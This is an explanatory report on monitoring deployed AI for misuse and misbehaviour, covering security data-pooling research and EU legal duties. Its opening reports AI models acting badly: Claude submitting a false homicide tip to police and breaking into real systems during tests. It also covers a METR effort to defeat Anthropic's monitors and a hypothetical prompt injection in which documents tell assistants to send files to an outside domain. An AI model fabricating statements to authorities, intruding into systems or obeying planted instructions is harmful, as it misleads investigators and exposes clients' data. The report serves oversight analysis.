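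The best-documented case began on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

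Anthropic had barred Claude from logging in or opening accounts, giving personal details, buying anything and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A monitor that checked Claude's actions only against those rules might have let the tip through. To catch it, the monitor would have had to detect that the form went to real investigators and that the statement was false.

The police had a record of the tip but no reason to connect it with an AI company. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. By Fortune's dates, that was 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

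The owners of such websites are not the AI company's clients, so they may have no contact at the company and no alerts. They depend on the company to find the messages and warn them.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August after more serious incidents, reports that the company had expanded its monitoring of the AI agents its staff used but had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but for most evaluations it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. Sampling works well for detecting a fault that affects every user, because almost any sample will contain examples. But a company that reviews one transcript in ten has at most a 10% chance of finding a single false tip.

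A search can miss serious incidents if it leaves out relevant records. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for the evaluation group METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January.

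Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. This was another correlated failure, because all four incidents had occurred in tests from one outside partner, whose configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

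A monitor's warning helps only if the people reviewing it take it seriously. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false positives. The warnings were about flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which Claude practises. Because they were dismissed, Claude trained on some of those tasks for longer than it should have. Anthropic then tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning.

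For its higher-risk tests, the company also built a classifier to detect when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier might stop a break-in, but the police tip came from a model that Anthropic had deliberately sent to real websites. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic had cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The company intends to keep it off until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

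### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Later in October, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (acting on goals or tendencies that their developer did not intend). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

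METR's reviewers called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This fairly light review relied only on the internal risk report, so the reviewers did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Outsiders cannot check the withheld examples, but the public version of the risk report already acknowledged that monitoring did not cover all of Anthropic's internal agents. After automated filtering, researchers reviewed about 50 records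 of agents' work a week.

A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. By August, Anthropic had fixed only some of them.

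## Security firms and insurers: what pooling attack data has gained

For ordinary cyberattacks, network security researchers have compared pooled monitoring with monitoring each organisation separately, a comparison missing from the AI companies' threat reports. They use firewall logs that organisations volunteer to a shared repository called DShield. A firewall controls which connections may enter a network, and its log records the internet addresses behind suspicious ones. The researchers use old logs to predict which addresses will be used to attack each organisation next, then check the predictions against later logs. The predicted addresses form a blacklist, whose entries a firewall blocks or watches closely.

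### Predicting attackers from other organisations' logs

An organisation can blacklist the addresses that have attacked it most often, but this list includes only addresses that have already attacked it. It can also use a global list of the most active attackers across all contributors, though many of those may never attack it. In *Highly Predictive Blacklisting*, Zhang, Porras and Ullrich (2008) tested giving each contributor its own list, which favoured addresses that had attacked organisations whose attackers were similar to its own.

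Suppose a bank, a hospital and a retailer have each logged ten attacking addresses in the past five days. The bank and the hospital have six addresses in common, the hospital and the retailer have four, and the bank and the retailer have one. The method measures the link between two organisations as

W = (shared addresses / addresses the first has seen) × (shared addresses / addresses the second has seen)

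The link between the bank and the hospital is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The hospital's link to the retailer is 0.16, and the bank's is 0.01. Dividing by the totals prevents an organisation that logs a huge number of addresses from appearing similar to everyone.

Suppose address X has attacked only the hospital and address Y has attacked only the retailer. Neither is on the bank's local list, and they tie on a global list ranked by number of victims. In Zhang and colleagues' method, an address starts with a score of 1 at each organisation it has attacked. The score then spreads along the links, multiplied at each step by the link's strength and by a damping factor, 0.5 in this example.

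After one step, X scores 0.18 at the bank and Y scores 0.005. In the second step, some of Y's score also reaches the bank through the hospital, adding 0.0144. The additions soon become negligible, leaving X with 0.188 and Y with 0.020. The bank should therefore worry much more about X, although it has never seen either address. In general, the scores for one address are

r = αWb + (αW)²b + (αW)³b + …

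where b marks the organisations it has attacked, W is the table of links and α is the damping factor. Google's PageRank uses the same kind of equation to rank web pages.

Zhang and colleagues then moved addresses that behaved like spreading malware up the list, and kept the top 1,000 for each contributor. They tested the method on 720 million log entries from October and November 2007. They built lists from five days of logs, counted how many listed addresses appeared in the next five days, and repeated the test 11 times. The method worked for only about 700 contributors, 41% of the total, because the others had reported too little or had too few attackers in common with anyone else.

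| List of 1,000 addresses | Average total hits | Approximate hits per contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 90,978 | 130 |
| Global | 90,879 | 130 |
| Customised from pooled logs | 123,098 | 176 |

The customised lists got about 35% more hits than either alternative, although Zhang and colleagues describe the gain as 20–30%. For almost 70% of contributors, the customised list matched or beat the global one in all 11 tests. The lists went out of date quickly, losing almost 30% of their hits after a week.

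Even the best lists had about 824 misses (addresses that did not appear) in every 1,000. Because every list was the same length, each extra hit from pooling replaced a miss, so pooling increased the lists' accuracy as well as their number of hits.

The lists were accurate, but few people used them. The team had released an early version as a free service, and only about 70 users had downloaded their lists over a recent three-month period, though DShield had more than 1,700 contributors at the time.

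### Choosing whom to share with

Zhang and colleagues' system requires every organisation to send its logs to a central repository. *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting* (Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito, 2015) tested whether organisations could gain as much by sharing less data, and only with a few well-chosen partners.

Two organisations first need to find out how many attackers they have in common without revealing their lists of addresses, which they can do with private set intersection. In one version, each organisation scrambles its own list with a secret key, and the other scrambles it again with a second key. The same address produces the same doubly scrambled code whichever key comes first, so the organisations can count the matching codes. If they shuffle the lists, they do not learn which addresses matched. Exchanging hashed addresses would not protect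 the lists, because a computer can hash all of the roughly 3.7 billion usable IPv4 addresses.

In each of 100 trials, Freudiger and colleagues drew 100 organisations at random from about 190,000 DShield contributors and let the 50 most promising pairs share data. They used five days of logs to predict the next day's attackers. When they chose pairs by the number of shared attackers, participating organisations made 105% more correct predictions on average than they did alone. Choosing pairs by the proportion of attackers they shared gave a gain of 58%, partly because it favoured smaller partners that had less useful information to share.

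Only about 19 of the 100 organisations took part in each round. The 105% is the average gain for organisations with an unusually good match, and those without one would have gained nothing.

When pairs shared only their records of attackers both had seen, they made almost as many correct predictions as when they shared all their records. False positives (addresses predicted to attack the next day that did not) rose by 4%, compared with 55% under full sharing.

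Sharing data helps a lot even when partners already know the attackers. Suppose an address attacked the bank on Monday and the hospital on Thursday. From its own log, the bank might conclude that the attacker has moved on, but the hospital's record shows that it is still active. The more recent attack matters because the prediction formula gives yesterday's events a weight of 0.9, the day before's 0.09, and so on. However, partners who share data only on attackers they have both seen can never warn each other about a new one, which is often the main reason for pooling.

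The cryptography was fast enough for one organisation to privately compare its list of 200 addresses with lists of the same length from 99 others in less than a minute. But the method assumes everyone enters a genuine list. A dishonest partner could enter invented addresses to find out which ones the other organisation had seen.

### What happened to false alarms

Extra correct predictions are less useful if they come with too many wrong ones. In *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) re-ran two earlier systems and measured both correct and wrong predictions. One system, a successor to Zhang and colleagues' method, collects all the logs centrally. The other is the pairwise system that De Cristofaro helped design. The test used 15 days of DShield logs from May 2015, with 70 organisations in each round.

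They also designed a hybrid, in which a coordinator groups similar organisations without seeing their logs, and the members of each group share records privately. The table shows results for one version, in which each organisation shared records of common attackers with its closest matches.

| What the organisations shared | Correct predictions | False positives | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Baseline | Baseline | 0.26–0.28 |
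| All logs, with a central system | Up to 99% more | 5- to 50-fold increase | 0.14 |
| Records of common attackers, in the best-matched pairs | 13% more | 13% more | 0.28–0.29 |
| Records of common attackers, in groups | 27% more | 33% more | 0.30 |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of predictions that are right, with recall, the share of the next day's attackers that the system predicts:

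F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Central pooling nearly doubled the number of correct predictions, but its F1 score was about half that of an organisation working alone. Its precision, the share of predictions that were correct, was 8%, compared with 18% for local predictions. At these rates, a bank that predicts 100 attacking addresses from its own logs would get 18 right and 82 wrong. To get 36 right, the central system would have to list 450 addresses, and 414 of them would be wrong.

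This result does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding, because they fixed every list at 1,000 addresses, whereas central pooling in the later test produced much longer lists. Likewise, an AI provider whose reviewers can read 200 alerts a day should compare pooled and separate monitoring at 200 alerts each. Otherwise, pooling might appear better only because it raises more alerts.

The hybrid made a modest improvement, predicting 74% of the next day's attackers compared with 59% for organisations working alone, while precision barely changed. The gains depended on how the coordinator formed the groups. With another grouping method, the average gain was 44%, but its standard deviation was 421 percentage points, so a few organisations may have accounted for most of it.

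Melis and colleagues counted an address as a false positive if it did not appear the next day, even if it was malicious but inactive that day, so their figures somewhat overstate the false positives. But nobody used the predictions to defend a live network in these three experiments, so the results show how well pooling predicts which addresses will return but not how many break-ins it prevents.

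### Threat-intelligence feeds that rarely overlap

Organisations can also get indicators from threat-intelligence feeds, regularly updated lists from security companies, volunteers or sharing groups. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files, mainly between December 2017 and July 2018. Some of the feeds came from companies that shared data through Facebook's ThreatExchange.

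Most indicators appeared in only one feed. The share was 73% for addresses that scanned the internet for weaknesses, 88% for those that tried to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other four kinds of threat, including spam and malware. Li and colleagues found much the same pattern in data from 2016.

Even when feeds overlap little, combining them can leave most of the problem uncovered. To measure coverage, Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so anyone who contacts many of them is probably scanning the internet. In three months, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanners. All nine scanning feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them, and only about 10% of those that had contacted more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

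The feeds also listed scanners late, most with a median delay of one to three days after the telescope first detected them, and one with a median of almost nine. Some feeds included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox or Bing, so a company that automatically blocked every listed address could have cut its own staff off from those services.

Expensive feeds did not clearly solve these problems. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading commercial vendors, in a market where high-end subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups appeared in both feeds. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second to list it was more than a month behind on average, though this is a rough estimate based on only 44 shared indicators.

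The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much the vendors missed, by the same reasoning as the earlier estimate of undetected operations. Over five months, the larger vendor's feed contained 13% of the smaller vendor's indicators, which suggests the larger vendor found about 13% of all indicators. The true figure could be higher, because the two vendors probably monitored different customers.

In interviews, 14 professionals who used paid feeds worried more about wasting analysts' time than about missing attacks. The head of security operations at an internet provider said one paid source had "a negative value" because most of its alarms were false. Customers may therefore reward vendors for sending fewer alerts, even if those vendors miss more attacks as a result.

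*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest sign that a large sharing community can contribute data that existing systems lack. It studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members, in the early months of the pandemic. The group mostly collected indicators from existing industry sources, and other abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the web domains on its blocklist when it added them. For domains related to COVID-19, the figure was only 25.1%. The group added most where the threat was too new for existing systems to have caught up, as is often the case with attacks on AI.

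### Cisco's protections for language models

Security companies are applying these methods to language models. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a platform that their employer, Cisco, uses to turn newly discovered attacks into protections for its customers. Cisco's guardrails are filters that check the prompts sent to a customer's model and the model's outputs.

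Every night, software collects new research papers, security blogs and reports of vulnerabilities. It gives each one a priority score from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is mainly the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source and E how easy the attack is to carry out. If the technique scores 5, the affected models 4 and ease 4, the attack scores 3.7 overall when its source scores 2 for credibility and 4.7 when its source scores 5. A serious attack that first appears on an obscure blog may therefore rank below a better-known one.

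A language model drafts a report on each high-priority attack, and an analyst checks the draft. If the attack uses recognisable wording, the analyst writes a YARA rule, a type of pattern search that Anthropic also uses. Cisco tests the rule on its stored prompts to see whether it would block legitimate requests, then releases it gradually.

A rule is quick to write, but an attacker may evade it by rewording the prompt. Cisco therefore also generates examples of the attack to train its detection models, which generalise better than rules. Releasing a new model takes days or weeks. Cisco first runs it in the background, scoring traffic without blocking anything, so that staff can spot unexpected false positives.

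Pooling means a new rule can protect all customers, including those that have never seen the attack. Cisco also collects telemetry from its customers, including their prompts "when allowed", and staff review detections and near misses to improve the filters. But the main sources of new attacks that Swanda and colleagues list are published research, security feeds and Cisco's own work. The platform is therefore better evidence that a company can distribute a fix widely than that it can discover attacks by comparing customers' logs.

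Swanda and colleagues say using the platform in real businesses has "validated the platform's effectiveness". They give no detection rate, false-positive rate or response time, and no comparison with a system that protects each customer separately. Cisco sells AI security products, so its claim is weak evidence without those figures.

Cisco could measure much of this with the tools it describes, because it can run old and new versions of its filters on the same traffic. Suppose a new rule matches 40 prompts that 12 customers sent in the week before its release, and the old filters missed 30 of them. Cisco could then report how many attacks the rule would have stopped and how many days too late it was released. If an attack on one customer had prompted the rule, matches at the other 11 would directly measure the benefit of pooling.

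### Insurers that scan their policyholders

Cyber insurers have a financial reason to prevent attacks, because they pay for the damage. Some scan their policyholders' internet-facing systems and warn them about new weaknesses. These scans can detect an exposed remote-login page, out-of-date software or a device with a known flaw. Insurers also know which policyholders later made claims, which gives them data on actual losses that the blacklist experiments lacked.

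If three policyholders suffer ransomware attacks through the same model of firewall, their insurer can search its scans for other policyholders that use that firewall and warn them the same day. The three victims could not do this themselves because they do not know what equipment the insurer's other customers use.

It is harder to show that such warnings reduce claims. An insurer that scans may refuse the riskiest applicants, and companies that act on warnings are probably more careful in other ways too. Either could explain a low claim rate in the insurer's marketing. In a fairer test, the insurer would randomly choose which policyholders receive an extra service, such as a phone call after the usual email.

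Even that test would need many policyholders. Suppose 2% of policyholders normally claim each year, and the calls prevent a fifth of those claims. With 5,000 policyholders in each group, the insurer would expect 100 claims without the calls and 80 with them. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 claims, so a gap of 20 would be weak evidence. The insurer would need about 9,000 policyholders in each group for the expected gap to be twice the typical chance difference.

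An outside scan is much less useful for insuring an AI system. It might find an unprotected server, but it cannot detect that a claims assistant has started obeying instructions hidden in customers' documents. The insurer would need telemetry from the client or the AI provider to find that out, such as monthly counts of classifier alerts and blocked tool calls.

If an insurer asks clients for telemetry and raises premiums when alerts increase, the clients have a reason to make their monitors less sensitive. They might also fear that the insurer would use their logs to reject a claim. The insurer could reduce both problems by rewarding clients for keeping good records and promising not to raise premiums because of the alerts in them.

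### From internet addresses to conversations

Blacklists work partly because two organisations that encounter the same attacker often record the same address. Conversations are rarely identical. One attacker might ask a bank's assistant to "list the administrator accounts" and a hospital's assistant "who can change settings here?" Private set intersection would miss the connection because it matches only identical items. A system like Clio could group the two requests by meaning, but it might also include a new employee's request for help.

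An address is also much safer to share than a suspicious prompt. It shows that someone contacted the network, but usually little about the organisation's work. A prompt may contain a patient's history or the terms of a merger, and removing those details may also remove the evidence that made it suspicious.

IP addresses are less useful in AI monitoring, because requests that pass through a client's chatbot carry the address of the client's server. Stolen payment cards, unusual email domains and fixed prompt templates are better candidates for exact matching. A provider could adapt Zhang and colleagues' method to these traces. When one client reports an attack, the provider could use the traces it shares with other clients to decide which of them to check first.

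Testing a pooled AI monitoring system would take more work than testing a blacklist. In the DShield experiments, the next day's logs showed whether a listed address had returned. AI logs don't record whether a conversation was an attack, so people would have to judge a sample of conversations, including some that raised no alarm. Without that sample, the provider could count the extra alerts from pooling but could not estimate how many attacks it still missed.

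Attackers can also contribute false data. Zhang and colleagues describe how someone could attack a company from forged addresses and report the same addresses to DShield from another account. The company and that account would then appear to have similar attackers, so the attacker could use the account to get an innocent address onto the company's blacklist. An AI provider that shared new patterns automatically would face a similar risk, because an attacker could open an account and fill it with prompts that resemble a competitor's legitimate traffic.

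The work on private matching may be more useful for clients that keep their own AI logs. In the earlier example of a service that matches coded phrases from five clients, the operator could test guesses against the codes. Melis and colleagues tested a design that makes this harder. The participating organisations scramble their records with a shared secret key that the coordinator does not have, so the coordinator can find matches but cannot test guesses.

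The design is also fast enough for a large group. With 1,000 organisations, comparing every pair directly would take each organisation about 16 minutes and a gigabyte of data. With the coordinator, each needs less than a tenth of a second of computing and 120 kilobytes of data. However, the coordinator must not obtain the key from any participant. That may be realistic for 70 organisations that know each other, but an AI provider has thousands of clients, and one of them might be the attacker.

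## Legal duties to monitor and legal limits on pooling

A provider needs a legal right to use the records it pools, even if it has solved every technical problem of pooling. European Union (EU) law is the best case to study, because it requires some companies to monitor their AI and also restricts what they may do with the data. Most of the duties are in the AI Act of 2024, and most of the limits are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

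### Monitoring high-risk systems

The AI Act's strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets credit or performs a safety function in a medical device. Most of these rules apply to the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. The Act calls this company the provider, but "system maker" is clearer because the company may have bought the underlying model from someone else.

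If a system maker builds a CV-screening tool on Claude and sells it to 300 employers, Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires it to carry out post-market monitoring. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* describes this as collecting and reviewing experience of a system in use to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. According to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which reproduces the current text, the maker must "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and cybersecurity.

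In practice this is a duty to pool data across the users of one product. If an update makes the tool mark down applicants who took parental leave, each employer may notice only a few odd rejections, while the maker could see the pattern across all 300. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" (the Act's term for organisations that use a system), but the article does not require employers to provide it. Article 26 will require them to monitor the tool and, where relevant, inform the maker. Article 72 also exempts the sensitive operational data of police forces, so makers may learn less about some of the systems that can most seriously harm individuals.

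Article 72 does not require a model provider to compare unrelated products. If Claude ran the CV tool, a bank's chatbot and a hospital's appointment system, Anthropic would have no duty under this article to compare the three. The CV tool's maker may still need information from Anthropic for its own monitoring. Article 25 will require the two companies to agree in writing what information and technical access the maker gets. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, adds fines for breaking that rule.

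Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the maker to tell the national authority as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker can send an incomplete report first.

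The deadline runs from when the maker "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On one reading, if an employer learns of an incident on 1 March and tells the maker on 11 March, the maker has only five days left.

National authorities must notify the European Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission will have its own pool of incident reports. It might notice that the same model was involved in incidents in six countries. However, an incident is reported only if the AI system is likely to have caused the harm, and this is hardest to establish when many people are each harmed slightly.

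### Which duties apply now

The 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the main high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter of the Act.

| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks and report serious incidents for the most capable general-purpose models | Model providers | August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
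| Articles 72 and 73 | Makers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, but the practical effect is disputed |
| Rules that define high-risk systems, require logs and oblige deployers to monitor | System makers and deployers | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats Articles 72 and 73 as already binding on makers of AI for many regulated products. The amendment to the Act was meant to give companies more time, so it would be odd if it made these articles apply to those products a year earlier than the original Act planned.

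The text better supports the opposite reading. The rules that define a high-risk system do not apply yet, and neither do the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check. The Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Any system on sale today falls into that group, although systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A maker could therefore argue that it does not have to report until December 2027 at the earliest.

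Even a maker willing to report would have found it difficult this summer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025. The Commission's list of national contact points included only eight countries, three of them provisionally. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template instead of the binding one the original Act provided for.

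### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The more immediate duties for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concern their models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith notes, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

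The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but all three companies have signed. The Code commits them to monitor their models after release for evidence that the risks have become unacceptable. Its suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. Companies can choose among these methods, so a signatory could comply without linking accounts across its clients.

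The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

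The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Most of these deadlines start only once harm has occurred. A provider that stops misuse early, as Anthropic did with the pilot platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf, might never have to report the case. The AI Office could therefore receive reports mostly about cases where monitoring failed.

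### What companies have promised in their safety frameworks

Signatories must also give the AI Office a safety framework, a policy that explains how the company identifies and manages severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%.

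Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not explain how the company would detect a new kind of threat. Such lists are a weak defence because they rely on anticipating misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for doing this as immature, particularly because a model's abilities depend on its tools and the software around it.

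These scores measure written promises, so Anthropic could run Clio every day and get no credit if its framework did not commit it to doing so. The standard is also open to dispute because it comes from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. The wording of a framework can still matter legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, and regulators have little to enforce if a company promises only that it "may consider" an action.

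### Limits under the GDPR

A duty to monitor under the AI Act does not override data protection law. The amended Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from two narrow provisions. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. It covers information about a patient named in a hospital's prompt, but not a bank's merger plans.

Under the GDPR, the client organisation is usually the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. The AI provider is its processor and may use the data only on the client's documented instructions. If the provider decides to use the data for its own purposes, Article 28 treats it as a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis.

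Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a provider that monitors across clients is a processor or a controller. The GDPR obliges processors to keep data secure, so a provider might argue that searching for attackers is part of the service and that each client can instruct it to do so. Others might argue that searching a hospital's records to protect a bank does not serve the hospital, so the provider is acting for itself and is a controller. A contract can help clarify the roles, but it cannot make a provider a processor if the provider in fact decides what the data is for.

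As a controller, the provider would most likely rely on "legitimate interests". It would have to have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people in the records do not outweigh its own. The GDPR's preamble accepts network security as such an interest if the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. The provider would have a weaker case if it claimed that the AI Act obliges it to pool logs, because Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks but does not specify which records they must use.

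Two further principles limit the search. Under purpose limitation, the provider can reuse data only in ways compatible with the reason for collecting it. Compatibility depends partly on how closely the two purposes are related, what the people concerned would expect, and how sensitive the data is. Data minimisation limits the provider to the data it needs, so if it can find an attacker by searching for one web address, it will struggle to justify reading every prompt.

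Stricter rules cover special categories of data, which include data about health, religion and political opinions. A legitimate interest is not enough to justify processing such data, and none of the GDPR's exceptions plainly covers a private company's search for attackers. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that the stricter rules can cover a whole collection of data if it contains even one sensitive item that the company cannot separate from the rest. Many clients' logs mix sensitive and other data in this way. The AI Omnibus widened an exception that lets companies use special-category data to detect and correct bias if no other party gets access to the data, but it created no equivalent exception for security.

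Sending data abroad adds another condition. If an Irish subsidiary lets staff at its US parent open a log stored in Frankfurt, that counts as a transfer. The parent can receive the data if it has certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, or if the two companies use approved contract terms and any extra safeguards needed. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier EU–US arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, so a company relying on the current one has good reason to prepare an alternative.

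### Contracts and professional secrecy

Confidentiality clauses can protect information that the GDPR does not. A bank's contract might forbid the provider to use the bank's prompts for anything except answering them, even if they contain no personal data. The provider would then need the bank's agreement before searching those prompts for signs of an attack on someone else.

For doctors and lawyers, the client organisation's agreement may not be enough, because the secrets belong to patients and to the law firm's own clients. Germany's Criminal Code makes it an offence for doctors and lawyers to reveal such secrets. Since 2017, it has explicitly allowed them to share secrets with outside service providers, but only as far as the service requires, and the providers must also keep the secrets. An AI provider needs to process a law firm's documents to summarise them, but it is much less clear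 that it needs to search them for someone who attacked a hospital.

### One attacker, three clients

Suppose someone sends a referral letter to a hospital, a loan application to a bank and a witness statement to a law firm. Each document contains hidden instructions telling the organisation's AI assistant to send any files it can reach to the same obscure web domain. All three assistants use the same provider's model, and the provider still has the logs. The hospital notices the attack first and reports it.

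The provider can search the hospital's raw logs on the hospital's instructions. If it discovers a breach of personal data, it must tell the hospital without undue delay, and the hospital normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify its data protection authority. Combining the raw logs of all three clients is far harder to justify, because they contain diagnoses and legal secrets and the provider has not shown that a narrower search would fail. The provider would need an exception for the health data even if the search were brief and automated, with no person reading the text. Those limits would help to show that the search is proportionate, since the provider could argue that the intrusion is small compared with the theft of a patient database.

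The clients could pseudonymise their logs by replacing names and account numbers with codes before the provider combines them. In September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that coded data may be personal data for the organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. If the clients keep the keys, the provider could argue that the GDPR does not apply to its use of the coded logs.

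Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning extends, and it is hard to apply to free text. A letter about a bus driver with a rare disease may identify the patient even if it doesn't name them. The provider also handled the original prompts, so it might be able to match them to the coded versions. In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR, and the EU's data protection authorities objected that the change would narrow the definition of personal data.

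**Indicators.** The web domain is enough to check for the other two attacks, and it reveals nothing about a patient. The provider could give the domain to the bank and the law firm to search their own logs, or the provider could search each client's logs separately on that client's instructions. The EU's NIS2 Directive requires member states to ensure that organisations can exchange such indicators voluntarily, and a separate EU regulation on banks' digital resilience lets financial firms do so among themselves.

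Some indicators are personal data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if the organisation holding it has lawful means to identify its user. A list of suspected attackers carries more legal risk, because the GDPR restricts the use of data about criminal offences. Lawyers may disagree about whether that restriction covers a private company's suspicions.

The GDPR does not apply to totals that are truly anonymous, but the provider needs a legal basis to produce them from personal data. The provider could announce, for example, that the domain had appeared in 14 documents that week. If the bank received five of them and learns that the law firm received none, it can work out that the hospital received nine. No patient is identifiable, but the provider may have broken its contract with the hospital.

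The safest course is therefore to start with the domain, search each client's logs for it separately, and ask for fuller records only where there is a match. But if none of the three clients had noticed anything, the provider would have to justify comparing their records in the hope of finding a link. The law is least certain in this situation, where pooling could add the most.

### Giving usage and incident data to regulators

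A regulator could receive information that rival providers are reluctant to give each other. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments connect data on how companies integrate and use models, how people use the resulting applications, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. They draw on information-sharing arrangements in other industries and suggest specific data that governments could collect.

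Combining usage data with incident reports would make both more informative. Forty reports of dangerous medical advice in a month would be alarming if people had asked chatbots 10,000 medical questions, a rate of one in 250. If people had asked ten million, the rate would be one in 250,000. A regulator with only an incident database could not tell these cases apart. Usage totals would also help a regulator notice when a provider reports suspiciously few incidents for its size.

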